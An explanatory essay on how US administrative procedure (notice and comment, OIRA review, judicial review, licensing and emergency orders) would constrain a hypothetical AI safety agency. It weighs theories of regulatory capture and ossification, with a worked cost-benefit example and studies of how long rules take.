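# Procedural Constraints on AI Regulators: Accountability, Capture and Speed

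## What process requirements are and what an AI safety agency would do

Process requirements are the legal duties that govern how a public agency reaches a decision, rather than what it decides. In most democracies, an agency that wants to bind private firms must point to a law that lets it act, hear the people its decision affects, give reasons and defend the result in court. US agencies must also estimate the costs and benefits of important rules and send drafts to the White House before publication. Most of these duties are older than any proposal to regulate artificial intelligence. Unless Congress provided otherwise, they would apply to an AI safety agency, a public body with legal power to set or enforce safety requirements for advanced AI models.

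An agency with the power to halt an AI model could halt a safe one by mistake. A government could use the agency to punish a company it disliked, and over the years the agency's staff could come to serve the firms they supervise. Process requirements guard against these problems, but each requirement takes time to meet.

A US order of June 2026 is an example of action with few of these safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came in a secret letter, without warning and on novel and uncertain legal grounds, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department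 withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

### The steps of a US rule

The main US statute on agency procedure is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). A committee of Franklin Roosevelt's Attorney General that helped prepare the act observed in 1941 that court review checks abuses of power but also slows agencies in their duties, according to *The first two eras of administrative procedure* (Mechanick, 2026). The committee wanted agencies to issue some rules promptly with little process, and others only after everyone subject to them had a chance to argue.

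Suppose Congress has created an AI safety agency, and the agency wants a minimum testing standard for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them). Before release, a developer would have to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and report the results.

**Legal authority.** An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that no existing US agency has clear power to restrict the release of frontier models in general. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, writes technical standards but cannot penalise anyone for ignoring them. Courts now expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency settles a question of great economic or political weight, so if an agency had only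 a vague mandate to promote AI safety, developers would first challenge its rules on that ground.

**Impact analysis and White House review.** The agency sends any "significant" draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of the White House budget office, before publishing it even as a proposal. A rule can be significant for several reasons, including an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, the figure in OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). A rule with an effect that large needs an impact analysis, a written estimate of its costs, benefits and harms, and the agency must show that the benefits justify the costs. For the testing standard, the costs would be staff, computing time and delayed releases, and the developers would know those figures better than the agency. The main benefit would be a lower chance of a disaster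 that has not yet happened, which is much harder to estimate in dollars.

Objections at this stage come largely from inside government. OIRA circulates the draft to other departments and checks that it fits the president's policies (Congressional Research Service, *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*). The Defense Department might worry about the effect on a supplier, or the Commerce Department about the effect on exports. People outside government can also try to reach OIRA, and *New OIRA Guidance Seeks Greater Public Participation in Review of Proposed Regulations* (Petersen 2026) reports that the office issued guidance in July meant to encourage this.

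OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) gives the maximum as 120 days, and a 30-day extension would explain the difference. *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from a think tank that campaigns against regulation, says reviews typically take about two and a half months. It counts 449 rules reviewed by OIRA in 2025, 98 of them economically significant.

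Congress could once exempt an agency's rules from review by the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) by making the agency independent of the president. Executive Order 14215, in the Federal Register (2025), extended the review to independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. The nearest parallel for AI is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must now submit its rules and guidance so that OIRA can decide which are significant. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) tracks how this affects the commission's timetable. An AI safety agency would face the same review whatever its legal form, unless Congress exempted it by statute.

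**Notice and comment.** The agency then publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires the agency to cite its legal authority and either give the rule's terms or describe its subject. Anyone may send written data, views or arguments. Agencies usually allow at least 30 days, and Mark and Scher put the period for complex rules at up to 180 days.

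This step was the APA's only real innovation, and concern about capture was one reason for it. Before 1946, agencies chose whom to consult, and Mechanick reports that some people at the time thought this practice was too closed. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Manual on the Administrative Procedure Act* (1947) describes the step's purpose as guaranteeing the public a chance to take part.

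A large developer might object that the testing standard duplicates its own tests, and a small one that it cannot afford them. A biosecurity laboratory might call the same tests too weak. For most rules, agencies hear from affected parties only through written comments like these. An agency holds a trial-type hearing on a rule only if a statute specifically requires one. *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey 2017) describes this procedure as rarely used.

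Because the standard includes a reporting duty, the agency may need a second clearance. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires budget-office approval before an agency puts identical questions to ten or more persons. Mark and Scher estimate that this process takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 days once the budget office's 60-day review is included. Some of that time can overlap with the rulemaking.

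The agency must consider the comments and publish the final rule with its answers to them and a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. These statements have become long. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) gives the example of the national air-quality standard for fine particles, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page explanation. The final text also goes back to OIRA for a second review, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

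If OIRA used 90 days for each review and the agency took comments for 60, those periods and the final wait would total 270 days, not counting the time needed to draft the rule, run the analysis and read the comments.

**Reports to the legislature.** The Congressional Review Act requires the agency to submit the finished rule to Congress, which can overturn it through a fast-track resolution. Congress can also bar the agency from spending money to enforce the rule. If the agency issues informal guidance instead, it may still have to submit it, because the Act also covers actions that are exempt from notice and comment (Department of Transportation, 2025).

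**Appeal to a court.** A developer that the rule harms can sue. It can argue that the agency exceeded its statute, breached the constitution or skipped a required step. It can also ask for arbitrary-and-capricious review, the test by which a US court asks whether the agency considered the relevant matters and explained its decision. The leading case is *State Farm* (1983), on car safety. Under it, as Mark and Scher set out, a rule fails if the agency:

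- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- ignored an important aspect of the problem;
- gave an explanation that runs against the evidence; or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view.

The judge is not supposed to ask whether the rule is the best one available. A developer challenging the testing standard would do better to argue that the agency ignored evidence that its tests do not predict real misuse than to argue that other tests would be wiser. If the developer won, the court could cancel the rule (vacatur), send it back to the agency for correction (remand), or do both. People who want more regulation can also sue, because courts may compel an agency to take action it has unreasonably delayed.

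### Rules, licences and emergency orders

An AI safety agency would probably do more than write general rules. It might also license or assess particular firms and their models, and issue emergency orders, which bind a firm before it has had a full hearing. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, contains versions of all three powers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. US law requires different procedures for each power.

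The APA separates rulemaking, which sets policy for the future, from adjudication, which settles the rights and liabilities of particular parties. Licensing counts as adjudication, according to *Administrative Procedure Act* by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure. If the agency refused to license one company's model, it would not have to give the public notice or a comment period. Its obligations to the company would depend largely on the wording of the licensing statute. The APA imposes almost no requirements on an agency in an informal adjudication, but if Congress requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", the company gets something close to a trial. An administrative law judge normally presides, private conversations with the decision-makers about the case are prohibited, and the officials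 who investigated the company may not help decide the case.

The APA exempts decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests from these trial-type rules. A decision on an AI licence might qualify if it depended only on a fixed test score, but probably not if officials had to interpret the score. An agency must meet special notice requirements when it suspends or revokes a licence.

The public sees much less of licensing than of rulemaking. Researchers usually look for industry influence in comment files, but these would not include most of the communication between an AI developer and the officials handling its application.

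In an emergency, an agency can act first and complete most of the process afterwards. It may issue a rule without notice and comment if it has "good cause", meaning the usual procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Rules that involve military or foreign affairs functions are exempt altogether. Courts read both exceptions narrowly, though Mark and Scher cite a federal appeals court that accepted the good-cause argument for a 2003 rule barring people judged to be security risks from holding pilots' licences.

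An order to a single firm, like the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, is usually exempt from notice and comment because it is not a general rule. It is still limited by the statute that authorizes it and by the constitutional right to a fair process. If the order is a mistake, it harms the developer and its customers while a court considers whether it was lawful. Requiring the agency to hold a hearing before issuing the order would leave the public exposed to any risk from the model in the meantime.

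### Accountability, capture and ossification

Caputo divides accountability into legality, which means keeping officials within the law and preventing arbitrary use of power, and democratic control, which means that the public and its representatives can direct and correct what officials do. Court review mainly protects legality. White House review and the Congressional Review Act mainly serve democratic control, and notice and comment does some of both. An agency can have one without the other. The Commerce letter came from a department under the president's direction, so it was subject to democratic control, but its legality was in doubt. An independent commission might follow the law exactly and still be hard for voters to redirect. Democratic control also carries a risk, because a president who can block a bad rule at OIRA can use the same review to favour one AI company over another.

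Capture occurs when a regulator's decisions steadily shift toward the interests of the firms it regulates and away from the public's. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI regulators look exposed to capture because they depend on technical knowledge that the firms are often best placed to produce. In one variety, "information capture", well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material, so a procedure designed to let everyone speak can end up favouring those who can afford to say the most. Removing procedure does not solve the problem either. The US government loosened the constraints on its agencies during the Second World War, and Mechanick describes how the War Production Board seemed to belong to the industries it regulated and steered contracts to favoured large corporations. A rule that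 pleases industry does not prove capture, since the industry may have been right.

Ossification is the claim that accumulated process requirements make agencies slow to issue rules, or unwilling to try. Caputo describes these requirements as layers that each made particular decisions easier to review but together made the system harder to use. The result is delay, expense and defensive paperwork. Mark and Scher apply this concern to AI. They expect model designs and safety techniques to change faster than an agency can write its criteria, and they want Congress to exempt AI licensing from parts of the APA, OIRA review and the Paperwork Reduction Act. Their timings show that the ordinary process is long, but not how much protection the public would lose under the exemptions.

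### Practice in the EU and the UK

The European Union has no general counterpart to the APA's notice-and-comment section. The EU treaties require EU institutions to give reasons for legal acts, and the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before an institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. Consultation and impact assessment rest mostly on the European Commission's own guidelines, and a scrutiny board inside the Commission checks the assessments. Companies can ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to them, but must meet strict tests to challenge a general rule.

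In the UK, a duty to consult arises from a particular statute, a promise or settled practice. When it exists, courts require officials to consult while the decision is still open and to consider the replies conscientiously. Ministers lay most regulations before Parliament, which can reject them but seldom does. Judges can quash regulations, though they set a high bar for finding a decision irrational. US findings about the effects of litigation may therefore apply poorly to the UK.

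### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have tested claims about procedure with theory, measurements of how long rules take, records of comments and lobbying, checks of impact analyses against later results, court outcomes, and comparisons of rules that skipped a step with rules that did not. For AI, the evidence also includes a few recent orders and rules, and the texts of bills.

None of these is enough on its own to test the ossification claim. Counts of days cannot separate the effect of procedure from the difficulty of the subject, because hard and contested rules take longer and also attract more process. Court records cover only the rules that someone challenged. Rules that agencies were deterred from proposing leave hardly any record, though half of the ossification claim is about them.

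Evidence on influence through comments is hard to interpret. Tran and colleagues recount that early studies found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence, while later work with more data found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, did. They also cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency that cites a company's comment may be yielding to the company or rejecting its argument in writing so that the rule survives in court.

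Most of the long-run evidence comes from US regulation of finance, the environment and the workplace. An American AI safety agency would inherit largely the same procedures, so findings about the procedural steps should carry over fairly well. Findings about the harm from delay carry over less well, because frontier models change a lot in the two or three years it takes to write a rule about a workplace hazard, while the hazard itself seldom does.

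## Theories of how procedure restrains regulators and how it fails

Arguments about procedure usually start from the risk of capture. Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, gave the standard economic account of capture, in which regulation works much like a market. Industries demand regulation, and politicians supply it through the state's power to coerce. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, list four things that Stigler thought firms want from this power: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, controls on products that compete with or complement their own, and fixed prices. Firms often prefer barriers over subsidies because new competitors can claim a share of a subsidy.

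Industries tend to win because each firm has more at stake than each consumer. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 100 million consumers to five firms. Each consumer loses a dollar a year and has little reason to read about the rule, while each firm gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists, campaign contributions and jobs for party members.

Stigler's evidence was thin. In the 1930s, US states where railways ran shorter routes set stricter limits on truck weights. Trucks competed most with railways on short routes, so Stigler took this as a sign of railway influence. Carrigan and Coglianese point out that sparsely populated states would have had longer rail routes and less danger from heavy trucks, so sensible safety policy could have produced the same pattern. Stigler's account also fits poorly with the deregulation of airlines and trucking in the late 1970s, and with environmental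 rules that industry opposed. In the economist Sam Peltzman's 1976 version of the theory, the regulator balances the demands of industry and consumers and gives neither side everything it wants.

Peltzman has also noted that a rule can improve safety and still protect large firms from competition. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of US drug approval, which established companies can afford more easily than small ones. An AI testing standard could therefore favour the largest developers if it were too weak to constrain them, or so expensive that only they could meet it.

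Stigler thought an agency would change only if its political support changed, so he did not expect better-behaved officials to solve the problem of regulatory capture. Later theorists gave procedure a larger role.

### Procedure as a tool for legislators

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast treated procedure as a way for legislators to control agencies that know more than they do. Procedure constrains an agency before it makes a rule. Legislators can also punish an agency after it makes a bad rule, but this takes time and attention, and by then firms may have invested on the assumption that the rule will stay.

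Procedure is useful partly because it warns legislators before an agency acts. When an agency must publish a proposal and wait for comments, affected groups can read it and complain to their representatives, who can step in before the rule is final. McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called this "fire-alarm" oversight in 1984, in contrast to "police patrols", in which legislators inspect agencies themselves.

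Legislators can also use procedure to favour chosen groups, which political scientists call stacking the deck. They decide who can take part, who can sue and who carries the burden of proof. US drug law, for example, makes a manufacturer show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 originally left it mostly to the government to show that a chemical was dangerous. Congress would face the same choice with frontier models. A licensing law might require a developer to show that its model is safe enough to release, while an ordinary rulemaking law would require the agency to justify each restriction.

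Procedures that help legislators control an agency do not necessarily protect it from industry influence. If the coalition that passed the law wanted to favour large developers, procedures that preserve its bargain would also preserve that favour. Raising the alarm also depends on someone watching the agency, and Caputo observes that the groups best able to do so continuously are those with money.

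The groups that procedures are designed to favour do not always win. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined the comment process for a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected fee cuts than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. This is evidence against deck-stacking, though from only one reform, and it suggests that people who stand to lose may fight harder than people who stand to gain.

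### Explanation as a costly signal

Matthew Stephenson, a Harvard law professor, proposed a different benefit of procedure in 2006. In his model, a judge reviews a technical rule without knowing how much good the agency expects it to do. The judge may not be able to follow the science either, but can see how much work the agency put into explaining the rule.

To take invented numbers, suppose an explanation good enough for the court costs the agency $3 million in staff time. The agency will pay this for a rule it values at $10 million, but not for one it values at $1 million. A judge who receives a thorough explanation can therefore infer that the agency thinks the rule is important, even without understanding the details. If explanations were free, every agency would supply one, and the judge couldn't tell from it how much the agency valued the rule.

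This only works if courts require the right amount of justification. If it cost $12 million, the agency would abandon both rules. The signal also measures how much the agency values the rule, not how much the public gains from it. An agency eager to please a large developer might value a bad rule highly, and the developer might help write the justification. And because judges see only the written record, the agency has a reason to spend time on the record that it could have spent on, say, improving the safety tests.

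Language models pose another problem for the theory. If an agency can use them to answer thousands of comments carefully with little effort, its answers no longer show much about how strongly it believes in the rule. Judges would have to look for work that still takes a lot of effort, such as new experiments.

### Ossification

Thomas McGarity's 1992 article *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* is the best-known argument that rulemaking procedure had become too burdensome. Congress had designed notice-and-comment rulemaking to be fairly quick, but McGarity argued that courts, presidents and Congress itself had since added so many demands for analysis and explanation that agencies had begun to avoid it.

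Each addition gives agencies a reason to do more than the law requires. An agency cannot predict which comments a judge will later consider vital, so it answers nearly all of them at length. Firms that expect to sue know this. According to Caputo, experienced participants aim their comments at the assumptions the agency's analysis depends on, and the agency then writes its replies for a future judge instead of the public.

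Ossification can lead an agency to issue fewer rules, weaken a rule to avoid a lawsuit, or use informal guidance or case-by-case orders instead of rules. The agency may also leave an old rule unchanged because revising it would take as much work as writing it did. Researchers disagree about how common these effects are, but failing to revise old rules would be especially damaging in AI. A testing standard that defines frontier models by the computing power used in training will need revision as developers find ways to get the same abilities with less.

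Some people do not see a slower agency as a drawback. In a 2019 review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, Jeffrey Pojanowski notes that some advocates of small government may accept court-made procedure as a second-best way to restrain the state. They would object to removing a procedure even if someone proved that it improved no decisions.

### Bagley's case against procedure

McGarity objected mainly to the burden of procedure. In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, also questions whether procedure protects the public as intended. He accepts that it can make agencies more legitimate and discourage capture, but thinks it does so "more obliquely than is commonly assumed" and can also make agencies less legitimate and more prone to capture.

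On legitimacy, Bagley points to the US Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates without notice and comment, White House review or much court supervision. In a 2018 poll, 63% of Americans viewed it favourably. This is weak evidence, because popularity differs from legitimacy, as Bagley acknowledges, and nobody knows how the public would view the Federal Reserve if it followed more procedure. A new AI safety agency would also lack the Federal Reserve's century of history.

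A stronger example is the attempt by two US agencies to define which wetlands fall under the Clean Water Act. Their proposal used a loose standard of "reasonable proximity" to other waters. They received more than a million comments, and the most common request about that standard was for a clear rule instead. The agencies agreed and set distance limits, which exposed them to a lawsuit. Several states sued, arguing that the final rule had departed too far from the proposal, although many of them had asked for distance limits themselves. A federal appeals court suspended the rule nationwide. By Bagley's account, the agencies still had no settled replacement seventeen years after the Supreme Court first found the older regulations defective.

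Bagley extends the worry about information capture to procedure in general. Anyone may comment on a rule, request government records or sue, but a well-organised industry has more time, money and expertise to do these things, so adding another way to take part may increase its advantage.

He applies this to the demanding form of arbitrary-and-capricious review that lawyers call "hard look". For such review to prevent capture reliably, he argues, five things would have to be true:

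- **Capture leads to action.** Courts seldom review an agency's failure to act, and doing nothing is often what an industry wants.
- **Resisting industry helps an agency in court.** Bagley doubts this because industry sues more. Of 106 reported challenges to agency rules in Washington's federal courts in 2015 and 2016, regulated firms or their associations brought 66, and public interest groups took part in 30.
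- **Captured decisions look more arbitrary than honest ones.** In practice, a wealthy industry can help an agency build an elaborate public-interest justification.
- **Courts prevent more harm than they cause.** The gain from striking down captured decisions must exceed the loss from striking down good ones.
- **The agency is the source of the bias.** Courts can do little if Congress wrote the favour into the statute or the White House ordered it.

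The first condition matters most for AI. A captured AI safety agency could decline to propose a testing standard, or could approve licences without asking hard questions, and people outside the industry might then have no decision they could challenge. Bagley offers an opinion on the fourth condition but no measurement, because his count of lawsuits shows who sues, not whether the suits made rules worse.

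### The reply to Bagley

The best answer from Bagley's critics is to distinguish procedures that let courts stop abuses from those that mainly add work. Mechanick (2026), in *The false choice between creating abundance and constraining autocracy*, argues that the core of the APA belongs in the first group. Starting in the 1960s, Congress added statutes that require special studies, extra hearings and more consultation. Mechanick blames these statutes for most of the delay and says they prevent little corruption.

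Mechanick illustrates the burden with a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made subscriptions easier to cancel. The commission spent over five years on it and held three oral hearings with cross-examination. A court then struck down the rule because the commission had failed to complete an analysis required at an early stage. Cases against the second Trump administration show the benefits of the core act. When the government ordered work to stop on a wind farm that was already 80% complete, a court blocked the order within a month. Another judge used the same arbitrary-and-capricious test to stop the government from ending New York City's congestion charge. Mechanick knew of only one case in which one of the added statutes had constrained an alleged abuse of power by that administration.

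Mechanick also blames two gaps in judicial review for abuses, including the withdrawal of funds from New York transport projects as political retaliation. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the APA does not apply to the president personally, and in 1993 it limited review of discretionary spending. Mechanick would close these gaps, repeal most of the added statutes and keep rigorous cost-benefit analysis for a small set of important decisions.

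This is a good answer to the claim that procedure in general does little to protect the public. Bagley acknowledged in 2019 that opponents of the first Trump administration were relying on procedure, but he called that administration temporary. The danger of a government punishing a disfavoured company does not depend on one president. The Commerce Department's secret directive to Anthropic raised the same danger in June 2026, and a sudden order against one company is much more like the wind-farm case than like a five-year rulemaking.

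The distinction is less clear than Mechanick suggests, though, because arbitrary-and-capricious review is part of the core APA and also, in McGarity's and Bagley's accounts, one of the main causes of ossification. The same test stopped the wind-farm order and leads agencies to write 200-page explanations. Kovacs argues in *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law* that judges have required detailed records, disclosures and long explanations that the text of the act does not call for. On her reading, courts could drop those demands and keep the act's basic test.

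Mechanick's court victories are also selected cases in which review worked well and quickly. They do not show how many sound rules the threat of such review delayed or weakened. They are stronger evidence for giving an AI developer prompt access to a court after an order than for making an AI safety agency write a longer justification before every rule.

### Caputo's trap and his remedies

Caputo sees the dispute over procedure as part of a "capability-accountability trap". A government needs experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and voters struggle to check what experts do. Capability here means being able to process information and act on the scale a problem demands. Accountability depends on what Caputo calls scrutability, which is how easily outsiders can understand an agency's reasons and identify who is responsible.

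He traces the problem to the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. Judges could not assess whether a railway's rates were reasonable, so by 1913 they were checking whether the commission had enough evidence and had followed a fair process. The science became harder over the following decades. During the Supreme Court's deliberations in *Chevron*, a 1984 case about air pollution, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The layers of procedure meant to make up for what judges could not assess eventually became as hard for outsiders to follow as the science, and agencies lost capability without becoming more accountable.

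Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has responded by making government simpler to oversee, but accepts that partisanship may be part of the explanation. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies on unclear statutes and gave defendants in some civil-penalty cases a right to a jury. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert commissions from dismissal by the president. Congress can therefore no longer count on being able to protect the leaders of an AI safety agency in this way. If the president can dismiss them at will, developers and the public will depend more on reason-giving and court review to keep political favouritism out of the agency's decisions.

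Caputo's own solution is to use AI to make complicated decisions easier to check. A legislator's staff could ask an AI system which assumption drives a rule's cost estimate and how the result would change under a different one. He also proposes three legal changes to govern agencies that use AI in their own work:

- **A Model and System Dossier.** The agency would record what each AI system does, how much humans review its output, what data it uses, how it performed in tests, how it has changed and which official is responsible.
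- **A material-model-change trigger.** If an update to a system in effect amended the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through new procedure.
- **Deference to audit.** Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had properly audited the AI system behind it, instead of deferring to its expertise in general.

These changes concern the agency's tools, not the frontier models it would regulate, but an AI safety agency might still benefit from using AI to sort comments or analyse test results. Caputo expects AI to help most with large numbers of similar cases, such as benefit claims, and less with technical rules. He thinks AI should not settle questions about values at all. Deciding to restrict a frontier model requires a difficult technical judgement about how dangerous it is and a value judgement about how much danger is acceptable.

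The dossier would also add another required document to a system that Caputo says has too many. He expects the total burden to fall because an agency could reuse one evaluation across many decisions. An AI safety agency that made only a few large decisions each year would benefit less from this reuse. It would also have an unusual conflict of interest, since the best tools might come from the developers it regulates. Caputo recognises that suppliers could gain influence over agencies, and he recommends audit rights, contracts that let agencies switch systems, and public development of the most important tools. His article proposes reforms and contains no evidence on how these measures would perform.

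### A worked example

The competing theories can be compared by asking what a particular procedure would have to achieve to be worth its cost. Adding a procedure is worthwhile if:

**(fall in the chance of a wrong order × cost of a wrong order) > (months of delay × harm per month) + (chance that a sound order is lost × value of that order)**

The figures in this example are invented. An AI safety agency is considering whether to hold a full hearing before it orders a developer to withdraw a model. A wrong order costs $500 million, and the hearing would reduce the chance of one from 30% to 10%, so its expected benefit is 20% of $500 million, or $100 million. The hearing would take 12 months, during which the public would suffer an average of $5 million in harm each month, or $60 million in total. There is also a 5% chance that the agency would lose a sound order worth $400 million because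 of the process, which brings the expected cost of the hearing to $80 million. The expected benefit therefore exceeds the expected cost by $20 million.

The result changes if delay is more harmful:

| Harm per month of delay | Benefit of fewer wrong orders | Cost of delay | Cost of lost sound orders | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $100m | $60m | $20m | +$20m |
| about $6.7m | $100m | $80m | $20m | 0 |
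| $10m | $100m | $120m | $20m | −$40m |

The theories bear on different parts of this calculation. McGarity's argument implies that delay is long and that agencies lose or abandon many sound orders. Bagley's implies that a hearing may prevent few wrong orders, or could even lead to more of them if the developer dominates it. If delay costs $5 million a month, the hearing has to reduce the chance of a wrong order by at least 16 percentage points to pay for itself. A reduction from 30% to 20% would leave the agency $30 million worse off.

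For AI, the harm per month is probably the hardest figure to estimate, because much of it may come from a small chance of a very large disaster. A disaster costing $50 billion with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each month adds $5 million to the expected monthly harm. At 1 in 5,000, it adds $10 million. No one can currently measure a new model's risk precisely enough to distinguish these two probabilities, but in the table the difference determines whether the hearing is worthwhile. The estimate of monthly harm must also average over sound and mistaken orders, because delaying a mistaken order does the public no harm.

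The fall in wrong orders is nearly as hard to estimate. People may never learn whether a model the agency kept off the market would have been safe, and a model it allowed may have caused no harm only by luck. The chance of losing a sound order is also uncertain, because abandoned orders leave little record. The length of a hearing and the developer's lost revenue are easier to estimate, although the developer has reason to exaggerate the loss.

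The formula assumes that money can offset harm. A developer can resume sales after a mistaken order, but nobody can undo a deadly engineered epidemic or recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so a regulator might reasonably accept more mistaken orders to avoid an irreversible loss. The formula also assumes that monthly harm is constant, though a model could become more dangerous as people learn to misuse it. Finally, it evaluates one procedure at a time. Mechanick points out that a procedure's value depends on the others around it, so a hearing before an order adds less protection if the developer can get a judge to review the order within days.

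The formula also treats every wrong order as an honest mistake. If a government withdraws a model to punish its developer, the harm goes beyond that company's lost revenue, because other developers may stop criticising the government or change their products to please it. A requirement to give evidence and reasons could deter such orders, but that benefit would not appear in any record of the agency's errors.

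## Counts of how long rules take

A delay's length is easier to measure than its harm, and researchers have timed thousands of US rules. Their results range from a few months to 19 years, depending mainly on which rules they timed and what starting point they used.

### Workplace safety standards

Some of the longest times come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety standards for most US workplaces. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months) from the first public sign of work to the final rule, including 39 months after OSHA published its proposal. The shortest took 15 months, and the longest, on scaffolding at construction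 sites, took 19 years.

GAO's average probably understates how long OSHA takes to set a standard, because it leaves out standards that OSHA had not finished. In 2012 the agency was still working on a silica dust standard it had begun in 1997 and a beryllium standard it had begun in 2000. GAO also counted only from a public notice or an entry in the agency's published agenda, so the average excludes any earlier research.

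Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons for the delays: procedural requirements added since 1980, changing priorities, and unusually strict court review. Courts uphold an OSHA standard only if "substantial evidence" supports it, which is generally a harder test than arbitrary-and-capricious review. OSHA must also show, industry by industry, that employers can meet the standard and afford it. Its staff visit worksites to assess this, but usually only where the employer agrees. Designing an industry survey and getting the White House budget office to approve it takes at least a year. A required panel of small businesses adds about eight months.

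Changing priorities can delay a standard even when procedure does not. In the late 1990s OSHA hurried to finish an ergonomics rule meant to prevent muscle and joint injuries. Instead of the usual team of five for a new standard, it assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office, half its economists and seven or eight lawyers. Other standards waited while OSHA worked on the rule. It issued the final version a year after proposing it, but Congress then overturned it.

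These explanations come from interviews, and GAO did not measure how many months each cause added. Standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. Accumulating procedure alone does not explain the drop after the 1990s, because the requirements remained in place. GAO could not explain the pattern, and EHS Today's *GAO Chief* quotes a GAO official admitting that in some cases the auditors could not tell why OSHA took so long.

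OSHA's fastest standard took 15 months and set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants in a single rule. A federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels. OSHA officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining other standards in this way.

An AI safety agency would avoid some of OSHA's difficulties. OSHA covers more than eight million worksites in nearly every industry. GAO contrasts it with the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which regulates one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year, so its staff already know much of what they need to write a rule. An agency that supervised a handful of frontier developers would be closer to the mine regulator if Congress let it inspect them. Congress would also need to not subject its rules to the stricter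 form of court review that OSHA's rules face.

### Major rules at other agencies

GAO's earlier *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) suggests that OSHA is not the only slow agency. It examined 16 rules, chosen at random from the major and other significant rules that four agencies finished between January 2006 and May 2008. The rules took an average of just over four years from the start of work, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The slowest was a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on the drug information that companies give to doctors.

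The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took an average of just over one year. Those from the Department of Transportation averaged just over three years, those from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) five and a half, and those from the FDA seven. The SEC's rules may have been faster because it was the only one of the four agencies exempt from White House review at the time, or because its rules dealt with matters such as online forums for shareholders, which need much less science than a drinking-water standard. Four rules are too few to separate the two explanations.

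GAO wanted to know how much time each procedural requirement took, but the agencies kept too little data on staff hours and spending to work this out. Officials said that two older statutes, the Paperwork Reduction Act and the Regulatory Flexibility Act, took the most effort. The second requires agencies to consider how rules affect small businesses. Officials were less troubled by the stricter economic analysis that the White House had required since 2003, because they already did this work or considered it good practice. A new requirement may therefore cause little delay if a careful agency would do the work anyway.

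### Counts of all kinds of rules

Researchers who study thousands of rules find much shorter times. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, tested the ossification claim with data from all active federal rule-writing agencies and concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" it. In an assessment for The Regulatory Review, *In Search of Slowness* (2012), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese puts their sample at 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006. Most went from proposal to final rule in well under two years.

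The study also compared rules that had to go through a particular procedure with rules that did not, allowing for differences such as deadlines and department budgets. Rules that went through White House review finished sooner than other rules, and the same was true of the three other procedures tested. The pattern reversed only for the minority of rules still unfinished after about 21 months. Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies pay more attention to rules that the White House will review, but that review adds to the delay when a rule is already held up for other reasons.

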